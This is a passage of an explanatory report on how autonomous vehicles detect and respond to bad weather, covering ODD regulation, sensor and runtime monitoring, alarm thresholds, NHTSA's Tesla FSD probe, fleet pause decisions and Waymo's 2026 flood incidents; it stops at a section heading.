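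Under these rules, set out in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company writes the ODD and the DMV reviews it. The company must name the weather in which its cars can't drive reliably, explain how it identifies weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition, and describe how the car will respond. It must also certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. A city boundary is easy to enforce because software can check the car's position against a map, but a limit on heavy rain is only as reliable as the car's ability to recognise heavy rain. A company that includes all rain in its ODD avoids having to certify such a limit, but must then justify how its cars drive in the worst rain the city gets.

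An ordinary robotaxi company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit a safety case. It must test throughout the intended ODD, but the rules set no minimum for any type of weather. If 1% of the miles were in heavy rain, each stage would include 500 miles of it. The DMV approves the application once it is complete and the department is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk".

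A company can add a weather restriction to its permit more easily than it can remove one. To remove one, it must apply again, update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. Adding one isn't on the list of changes that need a new application, so a company can do it immediately. This difference makes sense for safety, but it also gives companies a reason to ask for a wide ODD at the start and narrow it privately, which may be part of why Waymo's public statement is so broad.

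The CPUC's review can add months. The DMV approved Waymo's wider ODD on 21 November 2025, according to *Advice Letter 0004*, in which Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The CPUC's reply is dated 14 August 2026. The requirement for this second review dates from the CPUC's decision on Cruise's permit, which required a new safety plan for any change in permitted weather. Cruise and several of its supporters asked the CPUC to remove that requirement, but the CPUC kept it.

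If something goes wrong, the DMV can restrict an ODD by weather, area or time of day, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall.

The federal government doesn't approve ODDs. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags but not how well software drives in rain. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall, as it can for any car. Waymo's April restrictions became part of a formal recall this way, but only after a car had driven into floodwater. Texas, where Tesla runs most of its driverless cars, now requires state authorisation too, but relies largely on the company's own statements about its vehicles.

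Many other countries require approval first. UN Regulation 157, which Japan and most of Europe apply, covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. It has its own definition of an ODD, which France's transport ministry quotes in a 2022 paper. The manufacturer declares the ODD, and a government authority checks the system before any car goes on sale. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for weather that shortens the sensors' range, such as slowing the car or preventing the system from switching on. The regulation doesn't cover robotaxis, although the same UN forum has drafted a broader one for automated driving. Germany has had a law on driverless cars since 2021. A federal agency approves the vehicle, and a separate authority then approves the area where it will operate, so officials can consider local hazards, such as a flood-prone underpass,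 before service begins.

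## How a vehicle detects that it has left its domain, and what it does next

Officials can exclude a flood-prone underpass before service begins, but fog can thicken halfway through a trip, so the car has to keep checking for itself whether conditions are still within its operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose a robotaxi has the example ODD from the previous section, which requires at least 200 m of visibility, and drives from a clear neighbourhood towards sea fog. Its software estimates the visibility and the state of the road surface, and compares them with the ODD's limits. It also checks that the sensors are working properly, because an image from a dirty lens can look much like fog. As visibility approaches 200 m, the car can slow down or take another route. Once visibility drops below 200 m, the car has exited its ODD and must reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers call the drive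 to its stopping place a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. Remote staff may be able to help during this manoeuvre.

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) consider an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The truck has to measure the snowfall correctly, classify it as an ODD exit, and carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. If it recognises heavy snow 95% of the time, declares an exit in 99% of those cases and completes 90% of the manoeuvres that follow, it reaches a minimal risk condition in only about 85% of exits. Loba and colleagues suggest monitoring how often trucks in service miss snowfall and how often their manoeuvres succeed, but they give no measured rates.

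### Estimating the weather and the road surface

Lidar can measure fog from the light the fog scatters back, as in Lee's track tests. But the method uses echoes from the first 3 m of air, so it measures only fog the car has already entered. A car entering a fog bank at 40 mph travels about 18 m for every second the lidar needs to get a reliable reading.

Lidar can also detect rain from its effect on the road. Wet asphalt reflects most of a shallow beam away from the sensor, so road echoes disappear at a shorter range than on dry asphalt. Drops and spray add echoes from the air. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) cites earlier work that classifies weather from both kinds of echo.

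A single camera image may show rain, snow on the road and a flooded gutter at once, but the camera-based classifiers that Taylor and colleagues tested could not reliably detect fog. Vision-language models, general-purpose networks that answer questions about images, can instead look for a condition from a written description, without special training. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of them on 2,320 photographs of 232 road features and conditions. The best model identified the main feature in 73% of the photographs. On the 120 photographs that showed weather, three models scored between 69% and 77%, and the fourth scored 32%. With so few photographs, the differences among the top three could easily be chance.

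GPT-4o identified 40% of the features when given one long list of labels, and 73% when the researchers split the task among five specialised prompts that required step-by-step reasoning. Ünal and colleagues concluded that 73% is too low for a car to depend on while driving, but high enough to help engineers check routes in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But most of the photographs show daytime scenes, which are easier than a storm at night, and running five long prompts per image is a slow way to monitor a road.

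The wheels provide information about grip. During braking, *wheel slip* is

$$s = \frac{v - \omega r}{v}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\omega$ is how fast the wheel turns in radians per second, and $r$ is the wheel's radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0, and a locked one has a slip of 1. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared requires a friction coefficient of about 0.2. If the wheels barely slip, the road must offer at least that much, which rules out typical ice at 0.1. But it doesn't distinguish a wet road at 0.4 from a dry one at 0.7. To do that, the car would have to brake at about 4 metres per second squared, which would be unpleasant for the passenger and risky with another car close behind.

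### Checking the sensors

Software can detect a sensor's complete failure immediately because the readings stop. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists water inside the housing as a cause of short circuits and total failure. Mud on the cover or fog in the air is harder to detect because the sensor keeps producing plausible readings.

Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the picture while the road moves past, so software can detect it by looking for patches that don't change. A neural network can also learn to recognise dirt from labelled examples, although *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes a shortage of this data. The first public dataset, WoodScape, came from the car-parts supplier Valeo.

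Cleaning the lens also helps diagnose a poor picture. If the picture improves, the problem was on the cover and the car can keep driving. Waymo says one purpose of its automatic cleaning system is to let a car keep serving riders without pulling over. If the picture doesn't improve, either the problem is in the air or the cleaner isn't working.

Comparing sensors can expose a fault that no single sensor would reveal. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera detects none, at least one of them is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which studies deliberate attacks rather than weather, proposes using such disagreement as a warning signal. A fault in either sensor can produce the same disagreement, so the paper also suggests comparing current readings with predictions from earlier ones. If a vehicle was clearly 65 m ahead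 a second ago, it is probably still there, and the camera is probably wrong.

A third sensor doesn't always resolve a disagreement between two others. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar can both miss a stopped lorry that the radar detects, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. The software has to take into account which sensors the current weather affects, so it needs a good estimate of the weather.

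### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The signals described so far relate to conditions that someone listed in advance. Another kind of monitor measures how far the sensor data differs from the training data, so it can also respond to unlisted conditions, such as volcanic ash. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, covers both approaches. It points out that engineers often use learned models because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, which is a good reason not to rely on a list alone. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines monitoring for anomalies with monitoring of the vehicle's functions.

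One way to score unfamiliarity uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on ordinary driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the average squared error,

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original image, and $\hat{x}_i$ is its brightness in the rebuilt one.

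An unfamiliar scene isn't always dangerous, and a carnival float could raise the score on a clear day. Missing a dangerous scene is a worse error. Thick fog produces a smooth grey image that is easy to rebuild, so the score can be low when the camera shows almost nothing. Comparing the network's internal features instead of pixels may help, but a flooded road can still have much the same features as a wet one.

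### Missed exits and false alarms

When a car detects signs that it may have left its domain, its software must decide whether to carry on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes software in which a *doer* proposes the car's next movement and a *checker* approves it, rejects it or switches to a *fallback* that brings the car to a minimal risk condition. If the checker relies on the same fogged camera as the doer, it may approve a path into an obstacle that neither has detected.

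The checker also needs a threshold. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips, and 100 of them run into conditions outside the ODD. The checker gives each trip a score, which averages 0 on ordinary trips and 3 on trips that leave the ODD. Within each group, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The car stops if the score is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Exits missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 ordinary trips) | Share of alarms that are correct |
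|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 12% |
| 2.0 | 16 | 225 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 53% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor catches 93% of exits, but seven out of eight alarms are false because ordinary trips are so much more common. If $p$ is the share of trips with an exit, and a miss is $k$ times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold that minimises the total cost is

$$t = \frac{3}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-p}{p\,k}$$

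If cars leave their domain on 1% of trips, a company that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 1.5, and one that considers it only five times as bad should set it at 2.5. The best threshold also depends on the weather. If a storm causes exits on half of trips, the second company should lower its threshold from 2.5 to about 1.0. A car that uses the same threshold all year will raise too many false alarms on clear days, miss too many exits in storms, or both.

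Ünal and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they had models look for fixed features, such as road markings and signs, in a second set of street images. GPT-4o missed 8% of the features, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 2%, but 29% of its detections were wrong. The team considered GPT-4o the more dependable of the two, partly because a false alarm could trigger an unnecessary stop, which is a hazard in dense traffic.

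Averaging repeated readings can reduce both kinds of error. With four independent scores and the threshold still at 1.5, misses and false alarms both drop from about 7% to 0.1%. But if the readings are half a second apart, a car at 40 mph travels 27 m between the first and the last. The real gain would also be smaller, because the same drop of water may sit on the lens throughout and the readings won't be fully independent.

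### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US federal investigation concerns late and missed warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is supervised driver assistance in customers' cars, so its degradation detection is meant to warn a human driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

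One of those crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona on 28 November 2023. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the victim as a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car in sun glare to help direct traffic after an earlier crash. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to its degradation detection the next day. The woman's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has since settled on undisclosed terms.

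On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that caused an injury, and was looking into six more recent incidents that may be related.

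In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 65 mph, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake travels 58 m before the car starts to slow. The agency is also concerned about the updated detector.

The count of nine crashes may well be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance cars drove on FSD in fog and glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage broken down by weather.

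That request was part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026. The agency also asked for the thresholds of two pieces of Tesla's software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for counts of their correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the obscured area first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

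Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of misses. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

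Drivers also object to false braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed a separate investigation on the same day as the letter because it found that the braking posed little hazard to drivers. That case involved a different function, but a more sensitive degradation detector could cause similar complaints.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. No public version seems to have appeared, and there was no sign of a recall or a closing decision by early December.

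### What carries over to driverless cars

Unlike robotaxis, the cars in these crashes had a human supervisor, and their owners could use FSD in weather that might lead a robotaxi operator to pause service. But both have the same detection problem. A camera that no longer shows the road clearly may also give the software too little evidence that anything is wrong.

Tesla has said that it is developing its robotaxi system from FSD. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked which ODD conditions the robotaxi monitors itself, which ones only staff monitor, and how the car responds when it exceeds each limit. It also asked whether Tesla handles poor visibility differently when it develops during a ride than when it is present at the start. The timing matters because an operator can decline a ride at little risk, but a car already on the road has to stop somewhere. The public record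 contains few answers. Tesla's response to a follow-up letter in July 2025 is confidential, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

A driverless car probably needs an earlier warning than a supervised one, because it needs time to find a stopping place and reach it, while a human driver may need a few seconds to take over. If the nearest safe place is 300 m away and the car drives at 25 mph, reaching it takes about 27 seconds. A passenger who notices fog before the car detects it may be unable to brake. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has no conventional brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

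### Slowing down, rerouting and asking for help

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it compensates for a shorter sensing range. By the earlier formula, a car on a wet road that can reliably detect obstacles 40 m ahead can drive at up to 35 mph. If fog cuts that range to 20 m, the limit drops to 24 mph. Driving that slowly would be a minor inconvenience on a city street, but on a freeway the car behind might run into the robotaxi. The robotaxi should therefore leave the freeway while its sensors are still good enough to find the exit.

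Rerouting works for a local hazard, such as a flooded dip, if the car detects the water or another car warns it before the last turn that avoids the dip. It doesn't help much if fog covers the whole district.

Remote staff may recognise a hazard that the software has misclassified, such as floodwater that looks like wet asphalt. But they rely on the car's cameras, so they can't see a lorry that the cameras miss in fog. They may also be no better than the software at judging the depth of muddy water.

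Bad weather can also produce more requests for help than the staff can handle. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 100 requests an hour, and each takes two minutes. That keeps three or four people busy, and the operator has ten on duty. If a cloudburst makes 300 cars stop within a few minutes, they create 600 minutes of work, so the last car waits about an hour. Closing a flooded street to the whole fleet can prevent further requests, but cars that have already stopped may still need individual help.

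### When stopping is dangerous

Waiting an hour for an answer can be dangerous if the car has stopped somewhere that floods. In the underpass from the earlier example, surplus water raised the level by about 37 cm in an hour, or 6 mm a minute. A two-tonne car that stopped there in 5 cm of water would start to float after about 57 minutes, just before the last car in the queue got an answer. Stopping before the water protects the passenger, but it can block the only lane that other people can use, as the Waymo on Oak Street nearly did.

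In fog, a stopped car is hard for other drivers to see. At 50 mph on a wet road, a driver needs about 64 m to brake even with instant reactions, but if visibility is 50 m, they may not see an unlit car until they are too close to stop. Hazard lights help because a bright lamp is visible from further away, although the driver still has to realise that the car isn't moving.

A car park or side street on high ground is usually a better place to stop, but the car has to get there with the same poor sensing or grip that made it end the trip. The car is outside its ODD during this manoeuvre, so a company has to test minimal risk manoeuvres in worse conditions than it allows for ordinary trips. The company can also have the car start them earlier, for example when visibility drops to 300 m instead of 200 m, but this ends some trips that the car could have finished.

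Loba and colleagues suggest measuring the success rate as the share of manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition. If any stable stop qualifies, a car parked in an underpass that is filling with water would count as a success. A more useful record would include where each car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether anyone had to move it.

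## How operators decide to restrict or suspend service

Each robotaxi can stop when it meets a hazard, but operators also decide whether the fleet should be out at all. A tow truck can deal with one car stopped at the edge of a flooded underpass. If 200 cars stop in the same hour, the operator will run out of tow trucks, and some of those it has won't get through the water. No single car can account for this, because its sensors cover only its own stretch of road.

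### Why robotaxis fail together

On a dry day, a robotaxi usually gets stuck for a reason specific to its trip, such as a badly parked lorry, which doesn't make a car across town any more likely to get stuck. But a storm can reach every car in a city within an hour. The cars also run the same software, so if one mistakes a flooded street for a wet one, the next to arrive will probably do the same. Human drivers make that mistake too, but their judgment varies more, so some will turn back.

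A failure in Wuhan, China, shows what can happen when many robotaxis stop in traffic at once, although weather didn't cause it. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped across the city. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at 80 to 100 on main roads, where several drivers hit stopped cars from behind. Gioino (2026), in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, gives more than 100 and reports that passengers waited up to two hours for rescue.

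According to 凤凰网, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, so each one stopped where it was. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the police gave only a preliminary finding of a system fault and that Baidu had still not published the cause by early September. If the cars did lose their connection, each performed a minimal risk manoeuvre that might have been tolerable for one car alone. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle a lost connection sensibly without remote help.

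Operators can run short of help in any large failure. During San Francisco's power failure in December 2025, the number of dark traffic signals overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*. In a flood, tow trucks need streets that the water has blocked, and firefighters have more urgent calls. Emergency crews in Austin trained to handle Tesla's Cybercab in September 2026, ahead of expected severe weather, according to *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026). Borrowing crews from another city may not work either, because storms can disrupt several cities at once. By 25 May 2026, Waymo had suspended service in six cities after a week of storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

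### When pausing costs less than running

A simple rule is to pause when the expected cost of running exceeds the expected cost of refusing rides:

$$E[C(K)] > n v$$

Here $n$ is the number of trips riders request during the storm, and $v$ is the cost of refusing one. $K$ is the number of cars that get stuck, $C(K)$ is their total cost, and $E$ is the average over possible outcomes. If each stuck car costs the same amount $L$, and each trip has a chance $q$ of leaving a car stuck, the rule reduces to $qL > v$. The number of trips cancels out, so a large fleet and a small one should pause service at the same point. This stops being true when help runs short, because each extra stuck car then costs more than the last.

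In an example with invented numbers, an operator expects 2,000 requests during a two-hour storm. Refusing a request costs $30 in lost fares and inconvenience, so pausing service for the whole storm costs $60,000. Each trip has a 1% chance of leaving a car stuck. A stuck car costs $2,000 if a crew reaches it promptly and $10,000 if it blocks a street for hours. Crews can promptly reach 40 cars during the storm.

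If cars get stuck independently of one another, about 20 will need help, and the number will almost never exceed 40. Keeping the service running costs $40,000 on average, so the operator should not suspend it.

Now suppose that the 1% comes from a single cause. There is a 10% chance that the city's drains fail, in which case 10% of trips leave a car stuck. If the drains hold, no cars get stuck. The average is still 20 stuck cars per storm, but a storm in which the drains fail strands 200. Of those, 40 cost $2,000 each and 160 cost $10,000 each, for a total of $1.68 million. The average cost of running is now $168,000, so the operator should pause, even though the chance that any given trip fails has not changed.

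The spread in the number of stuck cars, measured as a standard deviation, is

$$\text{SD}(K) = \sqrt{n\,q\,(1-q)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two trips. With independent failures, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 4 cars. The shared drains raise $\rho$ to only 0.09, but the standard deviation becomes 60 cars. A company could easily miss such a weak correlation in its records, especially if it has never operated on a day when the drains failed.

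The operator has other options besides running throughout and pausing in advance.

| Policy | Cost if drains hold (90%) | Cost if drains fail (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run throughout | $0 | $1,680,000 | $168,000 |
| Pause in advance | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Accept only 400 trips | $48,000 | $128,000 | $56,000 |
| Run, but pause 24 minutes into a flood | $0 | $128,000 | $12,800 |
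| Run, but pause an hour into a flood | $0 | $710,000 | $71,000 |

Waiting to see what happens is by far the cheapest policy if the operator can react within 24 minutes, but pausing service in advance is better if reacting takes an hour. Reaction time matters so much because the crews can handle only the first 40 cars.

If an operator's only options are to run throughout a storm or pause beforehand, it should pause whenever the chance of drain failure exceeds 60,000/1,680,000, or about 3.6%. Just above that threshold, the drains would hold in roughly 27 of every 28 storms for which it paused. Pausing would still be the right choice, even though riders might reasonably complain about most of the pauses.

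These costs leave out deaths. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $14 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the operator should pause service if more than about one stuck car in 14,000 leads to a death, even if cars fail independently. No operator has had nearly enough stuck cars to measure a rate that low, so the decision depends heavily on a guess at that rate.

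Refusing rides has risks too, because some riders will drive through the same storm themselves. The operator bears little of that risk, so it has a reason to pause service too readily. But it also has a reason to run too long, because it doesn't compensate drivers stuck behind its cars. A mass failure can have much larger consequences for the company and its rivals. A few weeks after the Wuhan failure, Chinese authorities reportedly stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles, which Gioino says kept robotaxi companies from adding cars or expanding to more cities.

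### Restrictions short of a full pause

An operator can often reduce the danger without refusing every ride.

| Restriction | Where it helps most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speeds | Poor grip or visibility | Does little about deep water |
| Closed roads | Dips and underpasses known to flood | Misses streets that have not flooded before |
| No freeways | Hydroplaning and heavy spray | Sends more cars onto city streets, which may flood |
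| Fewer cars | Shortage of staff and tow trucks | Leaves each remaining car as exposed as before |
| No new rides | A storm that is getting worse quickly | Cars with passengers still have to finish their trips |
| Full pause | Widespread flooding or ice | Strands riders who have no other transport |

The restrictions suit different problems, so an operator need not apply them in a fixed order. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in four cities because of construction zones but kept operating on ordinary streets, TTNews reported. A company could use the same restriction for spray. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that Waymo said it had tracked the weather before that day's San Francisco storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. Cars still got stuck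 on flooded streets.

Reducing the fleet helps most when crews can rescue every car that might get stuck. In the hypothetical storm, accepting 400 trips would strand 40 cars if the drains failed, which is as many as the crews can reach. Accepting half of the 2,000 trips would strand 100 cars if the drains failed, and the average cost would be $98,000, higher than for a full pause.

Even a full pause doesn't clear the streets immediately. Cars with passengers have to reach a safe place to let them out, and empty cars have to drive to a depot, possibly through flooded streets. An operator that waits until conditions reach the limit of the operational design domain (ODD) will still have cars on the road when conditions exceed it.

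### Forecasts, alerts and reports from the road

A forecast gives an operator time to bring its cars in, but can't identify which underpass will flood. Waymo paused service in Texas in May because of forecast storms, CultureMap San Antonio reported. Official alerts come later and are usually more specific. Waymo uses them as one of several signals, and its Christmas pause in 2025 came after a flash flood warning. But alerts can come too late. Waymo said that roads in Atlanta flooded in May before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, according to Quartz (2026).

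Weather radar can detect a sudden cloudburst within minutes, but it doesn't measure the state of the storm drains. Drains near a bay empty into it slowly or not at all when the tide is high, so rain that is harmless at low tide may flood a street a few hours later. Unlike rain, tides can be predicted years ahead. ABC News reports that Waymo cited "historic King Tides", the highest of the year, as one reason for its pause on 23 November, along with the storm forecast and public safety advisories.

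City officials may have influenced that decision. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that Waymo described the pause as proactive, while San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the company "has agreed" to it. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, and Lurie was urging residents to run errands and do their holiday travel that day, before conditions got worse. Refusing rides was therefore probably more disruptive on Monday than it would be later in the week. But by starting early, Waymo didn't have to bring in its cars during a storm.

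Reports from the cars are the most direct evidence of flooding, but they stop when the fleet pauses. To decide when to restart, an operator has to rely on other evidence, such as road reports from the city or from human drivers sent to check.

Waymo has not published how it weighs these inputs, or what forecast probability leads to a pause.

### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese robotaxis

No US agency seems to publish a log of when robotaxi services pause for weather. Most of the evidence about other operators comes from company statements, riders' posts and volunteer trackers, which combine sightings of cars with checks on whether the app is offering rides.

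The closest Tesla has come to a public rule is the general warning about bad weather it gave Austin riders in 2025, which included no numbers. That summer, riders posted about trips that Tesla had refused or cut short because of rain. The posts are good evidence that this happened, but not of how often it happened or how hard it was raining.

In January 2026, Tesla started giving some Austin rides without a human safety monitor in the car, with staff following in a second car. Two days later, a winter storm hit the city. In *Tesla Quietly Pauses Its "Unsupervised" Robotaxi Rides as Reality Sets In*, Landymore reports that the unsupervised rides appear to have stopped after the storm. The service resumed, but a Tesla enthusiast who travelled to Austin for an unsupervised ride took 42 trips and had a monitor on every one. Putting a monitor back in the car is a sensible restriction for bad weather,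 and it lets the operator keep offering rides. But Tesla didn't explain the change, so the storm may have been only part of the reason or a coincidence.

In October 2026, Tesla extended its closing time in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. The service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, but Tesla later cut its hours, according to Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Musk attributed the remaining limit to pets in the dark, not rain.

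Tesla's small fleet also makes its pauses hard to detect from outside. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's Houston fleet at 34 cars in October. If the app offers no car during a storm, Tesla may have paused service, or all 34 cars may be busy because more people want rides in the rain. A tracker that checks only whether a ride is available can't distinguish the two.

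An observer could easily mistake an ordinary outage for a weather pause. Zoox's Las Vegas service was unavailable for several days starting on 22 January 2026, two days before the storm that hit Austin. Zoox gave no specific reason, but told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it would periodically take its free service offline for updates. There is no sign that weather was involved. Zoox has not published a limit for heavy rain or a record of weather pauses.

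Less is known about Chinese robotaxis in bad weather. Guangzhou and Shenzhen, where Pony.ai runs driverless cars, get typhoons and heavy summer rain. Before the worst typhoons, local governments order transport and most businesses to stop, as they did for Typhoon Ragasa in September 2025, so operators have little to decide. In ordinary cloudbursts, the company itself decides whether to pause, but neither Baidu nor Pony.ai seems to have published a rain limit or figures on how often it does so. Apollo Go's return to Wuhan in August 2026 is one example of restarting after a full pause. Service resumed first in outlying districts, where FintecDaily reports that some users completed trips while others waited a long time without getting a car.

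### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora runs driverless freight trucks on freeways in the southern United States. Its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that bad weather "constrained" its driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Aurora doesn't explain how it calculated this figure, which could be a share of hours or of days, and "constrained" could include trucks that only left late. The fleet was also small, with driverless operations expanding to just 10 trucks in December.

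Forty per cent seems high for Texas, where it rains for much less of the time in any one place. Part of the explanation may be the length of the routes, because a truck needs acceptable weather along the whole route. Suppose a route has ten stretches, and each has unsuitable weather 5% of the time. If the stretches were independent, at least one would be unsuitable

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

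of the time. Neighbouring stretches tend to have the same weather, so the true share for each would have to be higher than 5% to give the same total. A robotaxi on a three-mile trip largely avoids this problem.

The same letter reports 100% on-time performance for customers. Both figures can be true if Aurora scheduled loads around the weather or assigned them to its human-driven trucks. The on-time figure would then be a poor measure of how often a driverless truck was available.

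A trucking company should pause driverless service at a lower level of risk than a robotaxi company, even if its software is equally good. Refusing a driverless freight trip may cost fairly little, because goods can often wait a few hours and a human driver can take them if they can't. A crash involving a loaded truck at 65 mph, however, is likely to be very expensive.

In summer 2025, Aurora didn't let its commercial trucks drive in rain, partly because it hadn't finished validating them for those conditions. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said its test trucks already drove well in rain. Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) set a target of validating the trucks for rain and heavy wind by the end of the year, after which the company expected to handle "almost all observed weather conditions" in the region. In February 2026, Aurora announced that it had validated its trucks for rain,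 fog and heavy wind.

That didn't cover all rain. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists "more severe rain" among the conditions its next software release would cover. The company was also adding live rerouting, which could let a truck avoid a local storm if there is another suitable road. Aurora has not published the rain rates that separate these categories, and there seems to be no newer figure to compare with the 40%.

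## Waymo's failures on flooded roads in 2026

Waymo's cars got into trouble on flooded roads in San Antonio in April 2026, in Atlanta in May and in San Francisco in November. The results looked similar, but a car can end up in floodwater for different reasons. It may not detect the water, it may detect the water and respond badly, or the company may have sent it towards a road that was likely to flood. The chance that a trip ends in impassable water is roughly

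$$P = h\,(1 - d\,r)$$

where $h$ is the chance that the trip meets such water, $d$ is the chance that the car detects it, and $r$ is the chance that the car then responds correctly.

A car that detected 90% of impassable floods and responded correctly to half of those would enter 55% of the impassable floods it met. Perfect detection would lower that only to 50%, while responding correctly to 95% of the floods it detected would lower it to about 15%. Better sensors would therefore help little if the main fault were in the planning software.

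### San Antonio, 20 April

On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo later wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to the Miami Herald, which reported no injuries.

Slowing down is a good response to a puddle because it reduces hydroplaning, but it does much less in deep, moving water. The recall report doesn't give the depth or the current. A rough calculation shows how little it takes to carry a car away. The two-tonne car in the earlier example floats in 40 cm of water. In 35 cm, the tyres carry only 400 kg of its weight and, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, can resist a sideways push of about 1,600 newtons. A current of speed $u$ pushes on the car with a force of roughly

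$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_w A u^2$$

where $\rho_w$ is the density of water and $A$ is the area of bodywork below the waterline, about 0.94 square metres for a car 4.7 m long. The force reaches 1,600 newtons at about 1.8 metres per second, or 4 mph. A current at a brisk walking pace could therefore push this car off the road, however slowly it was driving.

Waymo left the entry for the cause of the defect blank in its recall report, so outsiders can only guess why the software slowed the car without stopping it. One plausible explanation is that engineers were trying to avoid unnecessary stops. Most water on roads is shallow, and a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. If entering impassable water is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. But near that threshold, about 49 of every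 50 stops would be for water the car could have crossed. Engineers who tried to eliminate those stops could easily set the threshold too high. The defect affects only "higher speed roadways", where unnecessary stops are most dangerous, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### What the recall changed

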